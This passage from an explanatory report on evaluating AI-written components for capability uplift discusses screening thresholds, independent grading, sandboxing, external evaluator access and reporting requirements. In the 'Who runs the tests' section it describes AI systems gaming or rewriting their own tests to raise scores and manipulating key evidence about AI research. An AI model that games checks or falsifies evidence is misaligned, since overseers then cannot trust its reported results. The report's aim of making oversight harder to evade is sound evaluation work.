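The 5-point threshold is deliberately low because a false alarm only costs money. Under the earlier assumptions about chance flips, a week of useless components would exceed the threshold about 14% of the time. A true gain of 15 points would exceed it about 98% of the time, but a gain of 8 points only about 74%. Because the comparison is with the last fully tested agent, an 8-point gain missed one week may still be detected the next.

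Four weekly screenings take 720 runs. If one in seven screenings leads to a 522-run comparison, the monthly total is about 1,000 runs, compared with 20,880 for testing 40 components separately. The search for latent uplift would add to the 1,000. While a 522-run comparison is under way, the developer can switch the new components off. If it confirms a large gain, the evaluator can split the batch to find the source.

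A small screening set won't detect an ability that none of its tasks require. The evaluator should withhold the scores from the system that writes the components and regularly replace some of the tasks. The scheduled full test is meant to catch what screening misses.

### Who runs the tests

The system that wrote a component shouldn't grade it. That system's tests are likely to contain the same mistakes as its work. In SkillsBench, for example, an agent set limits too loose to catch its own implausible output. If the system benefits from a high score, it may also find a way to raise the score without doing better work. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues point out that a system with permission to rewrite its own tests can game them.

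Using a second copy of the same model as the grader only partly solves the problem. On 23 of the 55 software repairs in the experiment by Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, a majority of 30 agents from one model family failed. Those agents were writing repairs, not grading them, but a grader may well miss the same things as the model that wrote the component if both are copies of one model. It is better to use a fixed automatic checker and have people read a sample of the results. The sandbox of the model that writes the component should have no write access to the tests, the checker or the records.

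This matters more as AI systems do more of the evaluation work. Anthropic recommends that once AI can automate AI research, analysts allow for the possibility that AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence.

A team that built a component, or needs it for a product, has reasons to want it to pass, so another team should run the test and someone outside the company should be able to check it. At present, outsiders depend heavily on what developers tell them. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, finds Anthropic's new reports valuable but still largely reliant on self-reporting. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on that policy, criticizes it for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

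Anthropic has useful criteria for choosing outside reviewers. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and shouldn't depend entirely on business from it or similar companies. But they review the written report, and Anthropic doesn't commit to having them rerun its tests. Its policy requires a review only when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or when the report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research and Anthropic has redacted information that outsiders need to judge the risk.

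The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluators. Because the Code doesn't specify what this means, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels:

- querying the model, with minimal information about it, for a minor update
- some access to the model's internal workings, with substantial information, for a significant jump in capability
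- full access, including the ability to train the model further, for a step change or when the release depends on the result

A generated component might look like a minor update on this scale, but evaluators can't test it just by querying the model. They need time and a working copy of the harness, with and without the component. If early results are worrying, they also need permission to train the model to use the component. According to Charnock and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, another evaluator, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is very little time to search for latent uplift with equal effort on both arms.

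### What the report must contain

For another team to check the result, the evaluator has to report

- the exact versions of the model, the harness and every installed component, with a hash of the component under test
- which system wrote the component, and which tasks, records and scores it had seen
- every difference between the arms, including tools, settings, budget caps and actual token use
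- how the evaluator chose the tasks, and which step of a threat scenario each represents
- how the checker scored solutions known to be right and known to be wrong
- what the evaluator tried in order to improve each arm, what it cost and why the search stopped
- the outcome of every run, including timeouts, cheating and whether the agent opened the component
- the access inventory before and after
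- the limits, when the evaluator set them, how often anyone looked at the results, and who made the decision

The checker's own test results are easy to leave out, but they can change how much the other results are worth. When Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues ran their checker on 50 known-correct repairs, it marked 23 of them as failures. They fixed the main causes and rebuilt the task set before the main experiment, but they warn that the new set is probably easier because it favours software their checker can handle. Without the test results, readers would have no reason to suspect that the tasks might be easier.

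Some of this material would help an attacker, particularly the component itself and the records of successful runs. The evaluator can give those parts to reviewers in confidence and publish the rest. Anthropic discloses every redaction in its Risk Reports and aims to give a brief reason for each, which would work here too. The developer should also keep the tested model available after a newer version replaces it, because, as Charnock and colleagues stress, independent replication depends on stable access to the same model.
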